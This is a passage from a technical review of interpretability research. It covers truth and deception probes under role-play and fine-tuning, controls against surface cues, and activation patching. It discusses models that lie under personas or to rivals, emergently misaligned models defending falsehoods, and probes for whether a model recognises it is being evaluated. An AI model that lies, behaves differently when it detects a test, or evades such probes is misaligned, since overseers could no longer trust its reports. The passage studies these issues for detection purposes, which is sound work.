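| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on in-character answers spoke fluently in character but defended only 14% of the falsehoods believed in their character's era, compared with 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Open Character Training went further and also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

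However, the figures within each row are not directly comparable. The 0.28 shift is for statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioural figures beside it cover 13 categories, including ordinary facts. The misaligned models defended false claims in all 13, even where the truth score had hardly changed.

The 0.12 for character training is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues found that at layers 24–30 their probe separated true from false statements no better than chance when the statements were in chat format. Elsewhere they report 0.12 as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements. At layer 56, where the probe did work in chat format, that gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction and a recalibrated scale. All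 of these results point towards the character's beliefs, but the size of the gap depends on how the probe was fitted.

### Why one study finds reversals and the other little change

The two studies used different models, and they also differ in at least four parts of the method.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn | The model's | The user's |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" | Last token of a full statement |
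| Probe training | Answers in chat format, including opposite day | True and false statements as plain text |
| Context | Several turns on the topic | Persona prompt, biographical facts or fine-tuning |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, so the turn alone is unlikely to explain the difference. One would expect the turn to matter because, if a user tells a model playing Darwin that the aether transmits light, the speaker is the user, and a record of what holds for Darwin need not mark the claim as true.

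The choice of which token to probe may matter more. "Yes" makes no claim without the question, so its activation may largely reflect whether "yes" is a fitting reply, while the activation at the last token of a statement can reflect the claim itself. Neither study compared the two positions on the same claims.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide a link between the studies, because they tested both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, along with Gemma 4 31B. They note that Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the false statements themselves, which leaves open whether the model would have made them. They instead collected short answers that the models wrote in character, under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Then they placed each false answer, and the same model's truthful answer to the same question, after the same persona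 prompt.

Their measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen truthful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and values below 0.5 mean that false answers tend to score higher than truthful ones. These are some of the results for Llama.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt |
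|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Statements plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

With the same model, personas and answers, role-play seems to reverse the truth under some probes but not others. The results in the first and last rows match Sturgeon and colleagues' conclusion that a probe can still detect ordinary truth after a persona prompt.

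Probe training can't be the whole explanation, though. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, learned from examples in which the model had to give the wrong answer, similar to the opposite-day safeguard. It never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models, including Gemma 3 27B, but the probe that Lampinen and colleagues built for that model still reversed. The most obvious remaining difference is between a one-line persona prompt and a long conversation in which the model's own turns support the false claims. Sturgeon's persona prompt for Darwin likewise gives his era and manner of speaking but doesn't mention the aether. Running the last probe on the chakras conversation would show whether the conversation explains the difference.

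### Impossible events and fictional ones

A story's content can also change a truth score, because stories contain many things that could not happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for representations of how possible an event is. They used four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between matched sentences' activations at the final full stop. They then classified new pairs by which sentence's activation lay further along the resulting vector.

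In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors distinguished every tested pair of categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. They also worked on pairs of sentences that contain the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The vectors also matched human judgement closely. For example, about 5% of people thought it possible to clean a cloud. The prediction from the vectors in Gemma 2 9B was 9%, while the prediction from sentence probability was 57%.

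Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that models use these vectors. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards the impossible changed its completion of "Someone fed the child with a" from "spoon" to "new song". Other results were less clear. For example, Llama 3.2 3B still described people hitting a ball with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable.

These were single sentences with no story around them, so possibility could not vary independently of fictional level, as it can in stories about Mara. Her wooden bridge is possible but exists only in the tale, and a guest at the inn could tell an impossible lie in the outer story. A probe that responds to impossibility would label the lie as fiction but not the bridge.

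### Three readings of a shifted truth score

If the probe's score shifts between frames even when the content is equally plausible in both, there are three possible explanations, and they predict different results. The score might track truth relative to a frame, so that "The bridge is wooden" counts as true for the tale and false for the journey. It might be a revised estimate of what is true, given everything the model has read. Or it might track which reply is expected in the situation.

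| Reading | When the speaker changes | When the role ends | When the prompt asks for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth relative to a frame | Score changes | Score returns | Score stays |
| Revised estimate of truth | Score stays | Shift persists | Score stays |
| Expected answer | Score changes | Score returns | Score reverses |

The scripted argument is evidence against the model having revised its estimate, at least in that conversation, because a model that had changed its view of its own consciousness would have no reason to change it again with every message. Fine-tuning is more likely to cause real revision, since its effects do not depend on a conversation. Emergent misalignment shifted the scores and also changed what the model inferred from false claims, but the two changes matched unevenly, so the evidence for real revision is incomplete.

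It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks the expected answer instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model sees a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true answer and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had more training examples, and it may only be reading a retained copy of the secret value, which the prompt states. Even so, its score shows that the activations still carried the true value when the first probe's output reversed.

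The negative margins in long conversations need the same caution. Lampinen and colleagues trained on cases where truth and the expected answer differ, which rules out a probe that only tracks instructions to invert. But all those cases came from opposite day, and success on one such conflict doesn't guarantee success on another. In a test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the model's turn contained either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. The probe trained on true and false statements in chat format, which had performed well under personas, had an AUROC of 0.105, meaning it usually scored the wrong answers in square brackets higher than the correct ones in round brackets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that many such probes transfer poorly to cases where the user expects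 a falsehood.

A variant of the frame-relative reading focuses on the speaker. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn from their training text to recognise truthful and untruthful kinds of author, which lets them separate truth from falsehood. A truth score might then partly measure how reliable the current speaker seems. But if the chakras conversation had simply made the speaker seem unreliable, the scores for general facts should have shifted too, and they mostly didn't.

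A model may also record truth relative to a frame outside the direction that a truth probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). A model could therefore store what Darwin would accept without changing its truth score. However, each kind of statement came from a different writing prompt, so the probe may have learned only that some falsehoods sound like old science. The activation would count as a record of the frame only if it changed for the same sentence about the aether when the speaker changed from Darwin to someone who rejected the aether.

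## Controls against probes that read only surface text

A probe could distinguish Mara's tale from the account of her journey by the tale's quotation marks, character names, storytelling phrases or position in the text. In a chat, the tags and message order are equally good clues to the speaker. Experimenters have to rule out such cues, and each of the usual controls rules out only some of them.

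Deception probes can easily react to deceptive wording alone. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested existing probes on honest uses of deceptive lines, such as an actor rehearsing a scene or a translator at work, and the probes often flagged these as deception. In a rehearsal, the lie belongs to a character, so a probe that took account of the fictional frame should not have flagged it.

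### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can simply memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that identified parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 options, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the gap between the two results:

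$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier for probes to access.

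*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. The objection matters for frames because almost any word can appear both inside and outside a tale. A more relevant control would give random labels to something the probe could plausibly memorise, such as characters' names.

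A simpler control is to test the probe on names and stories that were not in its training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) took a similar precaution when probing a model's written reasoning. It never tested a probe on a chain of reasoning that had supplied some of the probe's training data, because activations from the same chain are strongly correlated.

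High selectivity doesn't rule out surface cues, however. A probe that detects quotation marks applies one simple rule without memorising anything, so it would do well on the real task and badly on the random one, which would give it high selectivity.

### Baselines from words and untrained networks

Another control is to test a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations, but this works only if the classifier has access to the surface cues that the probe might be reading. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others". A probe on activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, was 94% accurate, compared with 47% for a probe on random vectors.

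Random vectors don't identify the word, so comparing the probe with them can't show whether it detects narrative understanding or only recognizes certain words. Two words, "for" and "therefore", account for 17 of the 25 causality labels. The 47% baseline is also low, because always answering "others" would be right 70% of the time. The study leaves a baseline built from parts of speech to future work.

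*Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, uses a stronger set of baselines. One classifier receives short sequences of characters, another receives single words and word pairs, and a third receives 14 statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. A fourth baseline averages the text's *input embeddings*, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. If a frame probe does no better than these baselines, there is little reason to attribute its success to the model's later layers.

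The margin can be small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers with a classifier that saw only weighted word counts. The word counts came within 0.01–0.03 AUC of the probe on Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B. (AUC is the same measure as AUROC.) The paper takes the gap as evidence of structure that the text alone doesn't provide. Strictly, that can't be right. A model computes its activations from the text, so for any property Z,

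$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;\text{text})$$

The gap shows only that the probe picked up something that word counts miss. That could be the frame, but it could also be word order or whether a word is inside quotation marks.

An untrained network with the same architecture as the model but random weights can serve as a control for some of these cases. Its attention still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a quotation mark can affect activations several words later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 randomised copies. In one version of the test, the copies keep BERT's trained embeddings and only the layers above them are random, which isolates what those layers contribute.

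*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows most clearly how much this baseline matters. It probed a trained network for chemical properties, then probed an untrained copy on the same 32,054 molecules. The untrained copy's scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's for every property, and for drug-likeness the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had clearly taught it something that the probes didn't measure.

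### New cues, matched positions and identical sentences

A probe may also fail when the surface cues change. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect malicious requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but classifiers based on word counts reached 84–100% on the same data. On other datasets, the probes' accuracy often fell sharply. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 99.4% to 0.5% on a set of entirely malicious requests, nearly all of which it classified as harmless.

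The researchers then kept the form of the requests and removed the harm, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 20.6% of one edited set as harmless. When they reworded the same requests, it classified 96.0% as harmless. The probe had evidently learned how malicious requests in its training data were phrased.

To run the same test for fiction, researchers would train a probe on tales that open with "once upon a time" and test it on dreams, stage plays and films that a character describes. They should also test it on factual sentences that contain cues from the training tales. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a model might represent a dream and a folk tale differently without relying on surface cues for either.

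Experiments also need to control for position. If the tale always comes second, a probe can predict the label from how late a token appears in the text, so the experimenter should tell half the stories in the opposite order or add filler, as the study of role probes did. Shuffling the labels can check whether this worked. *Represented but misread* retrained its probes after shuffling the labels within each group of texts from the same source. A probe that still beats chance after such a shuffle must be relying on which group a text belongs to. Shuffling labels among tokens at the same position would similarly reveal reliance on position.

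The strictest control on local wording is to probe the same sentence in texts that established different frames hundreds of words earlier. If "The bridge is wooden" appears once in a tale and once in a news report, a probe that uses only that sentence's word counts can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Lampinen and colleagues used a version of this control when they asked the same questions after different dialogues.

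Attention can carry information about the opening to the probed sentence, so a probe on that sentence may still be detecting the opening's wording. von Klinski and colleagues noticed this problem in their own data. At first, every truthful answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. They therefore also compared truthful and false answers that followed a shared persona prompt. For fiction, the experimenter needs many different openings for each frame, including some that use the language of fiction without starting a story.

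### Crossing fiction with quotation marks

A *crossed design* varies the frame and the cue independently, so that every combination occurs. Crossing fiction with quotation marks gives four cases. In a novel, a character may say "The bridge is wooden", or the narrator may state it without quotation marks. In a newspaper, an engineer may say it in an interview, or the reporter may state it without quotation marks. In both texts, quotation marks change the speaker but not the fictional level.

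Suppose a researcher trains two probes on quoted fiction and unquoted fact, then tests them on all four combinations. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| Test sentences | Surface reader | Frame reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, with quotation marks | 97% | 95% |
| Fiction, without quotation marks | 4% | 92% |
| Fact, with quotation marks | 5% | 91% |
| Fact, without quotation marks | 98% | 96% |

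The surface reader averages 97.5% accuracy on the two combinations from training, higher than the frame reader's 95.5%. Across all four combinations, the surface reader's average falls to 51%, while the frame reader's is 93.5%.

The average alone doesn't identify the cause, because a probe that guessed at random would also score about 50%. It helps to calculate how often each probe answers "fiction", written $p$ below, and how much each factor changes that rate:

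$$\text{effect of fiction} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{\text{fiction, quoted}} - p_{\text{fact, quoted}}) + (p_{\text{fiction, plain}} - p_{\text{fact, plain}})\big]$$

For the surface reader, fiction has an effect of $\tfrac{1}{2}[(97-95)+(4-2)] = 2$ percentage points, and quotation marks have an effect of $\tfrac{1}{2}[(97-4)+(95-2)] = 93$ points. For the frame reader, fiction has an effect of 87 points and quotation marks an effect of 4.

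When a probe reads only surface text, its failure is weak evidence about whether the model represents fiction. Fiction and quotation marks always occurred together in the probe's training data, so the probe could not learn to distinguish them. The model might still represent fiction in a direction that the probe didn't use. Researchers can look for that direction by training a new probe on fiction and nonfiction, each with and without quotation marks, so that quotation marks no longer predict whether the text is fiction.

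### Evaluation prompts in two formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. This distinction resembles a frame, since the same question could come from an examiner or from someone who needs the answer. Benchmark questions often have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, and user chats rarely do. Earlier studies had nonetheless trained probes to separate the two and treated high accuracy as evidence that models recognise evaluation.

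Devbunova varied context (evaluation or deployment) separately from format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and the casual deployment prompts came from a collection of user chats. Another model rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions to produce deployment prompts in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test.

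The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user prompts, and the paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both used the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
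| Casual evaluation prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's answers follow the format almost perfectly, and the other layers gave similar results. Several checks make other surface explanations less likely. Devbunova matched the two training groups for length, because benchmark questions had originally been more than twice as long. When user prompts were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe still classified almost all of them as deployment. Some rewritten questions had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the misclassification rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

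The 0% for casual evaluation prompts is weaker evidence than the 94.5%. The opening line of a dialogue, without the test question that followed it, may not suggest a test, and calling it deployment would then be reasonable.

The paired probe's success is also hard to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups as the training prompts, so it could have relied on features specific to each group, such as traces of the dialogue dataset or the style of the model that rewrote the user prompts. Once a user's question has been rewritten as multiple choice, such features may be the only evidence in the text of where it came from. A stronger test would hold out an entire source, for instance by training on one kind of casual test and testing on another.

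In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) summarize Devbunova's result by saying that the paired design recovers "a genuine context signal", but they didn't retrain the paired probe. Their own experiments on the crossed prompts found a weaker signal. When they asked models to classify the prompts directly, the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts.

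Probes for ten Gemma models, trained on a different set of contrasting prompts and tested on the crossed ones, scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, but their averages across layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. Choosing the best of dozens of layers makes a probe look better than it is. These results are consistent with some signal of context that survives a change of format, though far weaker than the paired probe's near-perfect scores suggest.

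In another test, Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts by adding instructions before or after the original text. A probe on Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even though the model's own answers became much less accurate. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the representation survived, but any surface cues in the original wording were still available to the probe.

A crossed design also controls only for cues that someone has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests, in which truth conflicted with how likely an answer was, with what a persona believed, or with whether the answer followed instructions. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in all three. When both answers came after a persona prompt, its AUROC was only 0.171, so the three tests must have left some confound uncontrolled.

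### When the model itself takes the shortcut

Better training data can stop a probe from relying on position, but it can't help if the model itself uses position as a proxy for the speaker. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found this in models they had trained to treat the system message as instructions and the user message as data. For example, if the system message asked the model to classify a question and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right response was "Hypothetical".

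Llama 3 8B first learned to rely on the type of task rather than the message roles, so swapping the contents of the system and user messages left its output largely unchanged. After the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attempts to extract its system prompt, up from 33%.

That model took a different shortcut by favouring text near the start. When general instructions such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main instruction, the model became much more likely to obey the user's text. In one test, its accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. The same additions did much less harm after the main instruction, even though they were still in the system message.

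The added sentences had their own meaning, so the researchers also tried inserting tokens with almost no content. Finally, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers the model receives with its tokens. Both changes gradually weakened the model's tendency to treat the system message as instructions, so distance from the start affected its behaviour independently of the words.

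These experiments measured the models' behavior and used no probes, but they show why a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret even if the probe is faithful. In such a model, a probe could correctly detect that text is close to the start, and a researcher whose system messages always came first would mistake this for a representation of the system role.

Older models often kept predicting words that fit a hypothetical world after the text had returned to the real one. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models passages such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. In reality, families feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages". The second sentence is about the real world, so "fish" fits, but the word "vegetarians" suggests "cabbages". The table shows how often some of the models preferred the counterfactual word in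 the larger, automatically generated set.

| Model | Second sentence stays in the hypothetical | Second sentence returns to reality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially, and on a smaller set of hand-written passages its rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because it changes the frame while leaving the misleading word in place.

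### Reconstructing activations from labels

In natural text, frame and surface cues are often correlated, and a researcher may not be able to balance them completely. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an *encoding probe*, which works in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. It predicts the activation from a set of labelled features. The researcher then removes one feature, fits the probe again, and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. The measure is unexplained variance, the squared prediction error as a share of the activation's total variance:

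$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \text{contribution of } F = \text{UV}_{\text{without } F} - \text{UV}_{\text{all features}}$$

Suppose F is +1 for fiction and −1 for fact, Q is +1 with quotation marks and −1 without, and each value is equally common. If F and Q agree in 95% of sentences, their correlation is 0.9. Suppose also that one number in the activation equals Q. An ordinary probe can use that number to predict fiction with 95% accuracy, although it records only quotation marks. An encoding probe instead predicts the number from F and Q. Because Q already predicts it exactly, the contribution of F is zero.

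If the number is instead $aF + bQ$ plus unrelated noise, removing F increases the unexplained variance by $a^2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.19a^2$, before dividing by the total variance. The correlation reduces fiction's measured contribution but doesn't eliminate it, whereas a perfect correlation would make it zero whatever the value of $a$. The method therefore still needs some sentences that are fictional without quotation marks, or that have quotation marks without being fictional, though far fewer than a balanced crossed design does.

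Shen and colleagues applied the method mainly to speech models, where "speaker" means the person whose voice is in the recording. In one such model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet removing speaker identity from the encoding probe increased unexplained variance less than removing either the phonetic or acoustic features. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity was still decodable but contributed very little.

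Shen and colleagues also studied BERT, where grammar and word meaning are correlated. Removing either the grammatical or the word-meaning features made the prediction worse, so information about the words couldn't fully account for the grammatical information. A similar analysis of stories could include names, punctuation, position and genre words alongside the frame. If the researcher left out storytelling style, the analysis would attribute to the frame any variance that style explained. Shen and colleagues' version is also linear, so it could miss nonlinear relationships.

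### Decodable does not mean used

Suppose a probe for fictional level works on new stories with new names and openings, at matched positions, in identical sentences and in all four cells of a crossed design. Suppose also that untrained networks and word counts do much worse, and that adding fictional level improves an encoding probe that already includes the other features. These results would be good evidence that the activations carry information about the frame itself, but not that the model uses this information to answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites earlier work that tested whether a model uses decoded information by removing the decoded direction and measuring the change in the model's performance.

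Encoding probes also can't show whether the model uses a feature. They measure how much of the variance in activations the feature explains, but a later layer may ignore a feature that explains a lot or depend on one that explains little. Even if the activation at "wooden" perfectly marks the word as part of Mara's tale, the model might answer the user's question from the text without using that mark. Erasing the mark would then leave the answer unchanged, and no probe could have predicted that from the activations alone.

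## Activation patching between frames

Activation patching can test whether a model uses information that a probe can read from its activations. It replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another run of the same model. The replacement is therefore one the model can produce, but it may not fit the new text, which can make the result misleading.

### How a patch works

Suppose two prompts contain the same story about Mara but end with different questions. The base prompt asks what the bridge on her journey is made of, and the donor prompt asks about the bridge in her tale. A patch takes four steps.

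1. Run the model on both prompts and check that it answers "stone" to the base prompt and "wooden" to the donor prompt.
2. Choose a layer and a token, and save the donor run's activation there.
3. Run the base prompt again, replace its activation at that layer and token with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from it.
4. Compare the new answer with the original one.

The patched token must be one where the activations differ between the two runs. Here both prompts begin with the same story, so the story's activations are identical, and only a patch at the question or after it can change anything. Testing for a mark at the word "wooden" inside the story requires two different stories.

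Researchers usually repeat the patch at many layers because the best layer is rarely obvious in advance. An activation in the first layers mostly reflects the word at that token, while the final token's activation in the last layers mostly reflects the answer. A patch at an earlier token stops working once the relevant information has been copied to later tokens, so the layers where it works show roughly when the information moves.

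A patch can also replace only part of an activation. If $P$ is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along some chosen directions, and $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{donor}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

If the base activation is (2, 1), the donor activation is (5, −3), and the patch replaces only the second number, the result is (2, −3).

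### Measuring the change

Before the softmax function produces probabilities, the model gives each possible next token a score called a *logit*. Let $D$ be the logit of "wooden" minus the logit of "stone". The *normalised effect* is the share of the distance from the base run to the donor run that the patch covers:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

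This measure is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the donor's preference. For *interchange intervention accuracy*, the experimenter uses a hypothesis about how the model works to predict the answer for each patch, then reports the share of cases in which the patched model gives that answer. These three cases are invented, and the hypothesis predicts "wooden" in all of them.

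| Story | $D$, base | $D$, donor | $D$, patched | Normalised effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | Wooden |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | −1 | 0.375 | Stone |
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | Wooden |

The average normalised effect is 0.625, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 67%. The normalised effect gives partial credit for story 2, where the patch narrowed the gap without changing the answer. But it is only suitable when a successful patch should move the model towards the donor's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy can be used with any predicted answer, including one that neither run gave.

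Neither measure is very informative without a control. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) replaced a single random direction in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and got the predicted answer 58% of the time. They therefore judge success by the margin over random directions. For one set of tests, they rescale this margin so that 0 is the random result and 1 is the best result from a patch designed for the task.

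### What a patch carries

Replacing a whole activation copies over everything that differs between the runs at that token. In the bridge example, a patch at the last token copies the model's record of the frame, if it has one, along with traces of the question's wording, the order of mention and, in late layers, the answer itself. Even a perfect score would not show which of these changed "stone" to "wooden".

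If both prompts end with "Answer:", a patch can replace the colon's activation in one run with its activation from the other. The token is the same in both runs, so any effect must come from information about earlier text in the colon's activation. By contrast, replacing the activation of "stone" with that of "wooden" in an early layer would be much like editing the story. The colon's activation may still contain a lot of information about the earlier text. Experimenters can narrow down which information causes the effect by making the prompts almost identical, or by choosing prompts for which each kind of information would produce a different answer.

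### Patching a persona and a weekday

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used the system prompt to give a model a persona such as "good student" or "bad student", then had it answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The prompts were almost identical, differing by one word in most of the ten pairs of personas. For each pair, they selected the questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other, and patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. Their score was the rise in the correct option's logit minus the average rise across all four options.

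In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, patching the first few MLP layers and some middle attention layers had the largest effects. In the first MLP layer, patching only the persona word worked almost as well as patching every token, but the effect of patching only that word faded quickly in later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLP layers turn the word into a richer representation, which attention then passes on. That is plausible, but patching the persona word in the first layer is nearly the same as replacing "bad" with "good" in the prompt.

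The selection of questions also limits what the scores mean. The model answered 272 questions correctly only as a good student, and 245 correctly only as a bad student. Because these numbers are so close, many of these questions were probably ones where any small change could alter the answer. The patch moves a description attached to the speaker, and the score measures only whether the correct answer recovers. The experiment doesn't move a frame, because the assistant is the speaker in both runs and neither run contains a story.

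*Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) replaces the activation for one weekday with the activation for another. The prompts redefine the order of the weekdays and then ask which day follows a given one. If the new order begins Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Tuesday, and the question asks what comes after Monday, the model should answer "Friday". Replacing the activation at "Monday" with one for Friday should change the answer to "Tuesday". Under the ordinary calendar, the same patch should produce "Saturday".

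Both predictions held every time in the largest Gemma 4 model, across 42 pairs of days and two invented orders. Patching in random vectors of the same length as the real activations succeeded about 14% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Patching the token next to the weekday also worked in the earliest layers, but its success rate fell to chance by the middle of the network, where patching the weekday itself still worked. In the smallest Gemma model, the patch worked 90% of the time at its best layer under the invented order and never under the ordinary one.

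This patch moves an entity, so the question is now effectively about a different day and the answer changes. The patch doesn't change the calendar, because both activations came from text with the same redefined calendar, which resembles a small fiction in that Friday follows Monday only within it.

David and Fomin go further and conclude that the model applies the context's order to the inserted day. But the activation for Friday came from a prompt that had already stated the order, so it might have contained "followed by Tuesday" before the patch. Taking Friday's activation from a prompt with the ordinary calendar would distinguish the two explanations. The model could then answer "Tuesday" only by using the order in the base prompt, whereas "Saturday" would mean that the activation already encoded which day comes next.

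### How models keep track of beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues used prompts in which different kinds of information lead to different answers. The prompts contain short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen the contents.

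Most of the experiments used Llama 3 70B, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly. Each test used 80 pairs of stories for which the model had answered correctly, and the researchers repeated the patch at every layer.

They propose that the model first gives each item an *ordering ID*, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. The model then answers in two stages, which they call *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores one copy, the *address*, alongside information it may need later. It places the other, the *pointer*, at the token where it needs that information, and attention finds the matching address.

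In the *binding lookback*, the token for the drink stores the ordering IDs of a character and a container as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their IDs form a pointer at the last token. Attention matches this pointer to the address at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's own ordering ID, "second". In the *answer lookback*, "second" becomes the pointer. Attention matches it to "coffee" again and retrieves the word itself.

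The two stages predict that for part of the computation, the last token contains "the second drink" but not yet "coffee".

### From coffee to beer

The test replaces the activation at the base prompt's final colon with the one from a donor prompt. The base story is about Bob and Carla, and its answer is "coffee". In the donor story, Carla and her cup come first, and both drinks are new. Carla has tea, so the donor's answer is "tea", the first drink in its story. The patched model's output depends on what information the colon's activation carries.

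| If the patch carries | The answer should be |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Tea |
| A request for whatever is in Carla's cup | Coffee |
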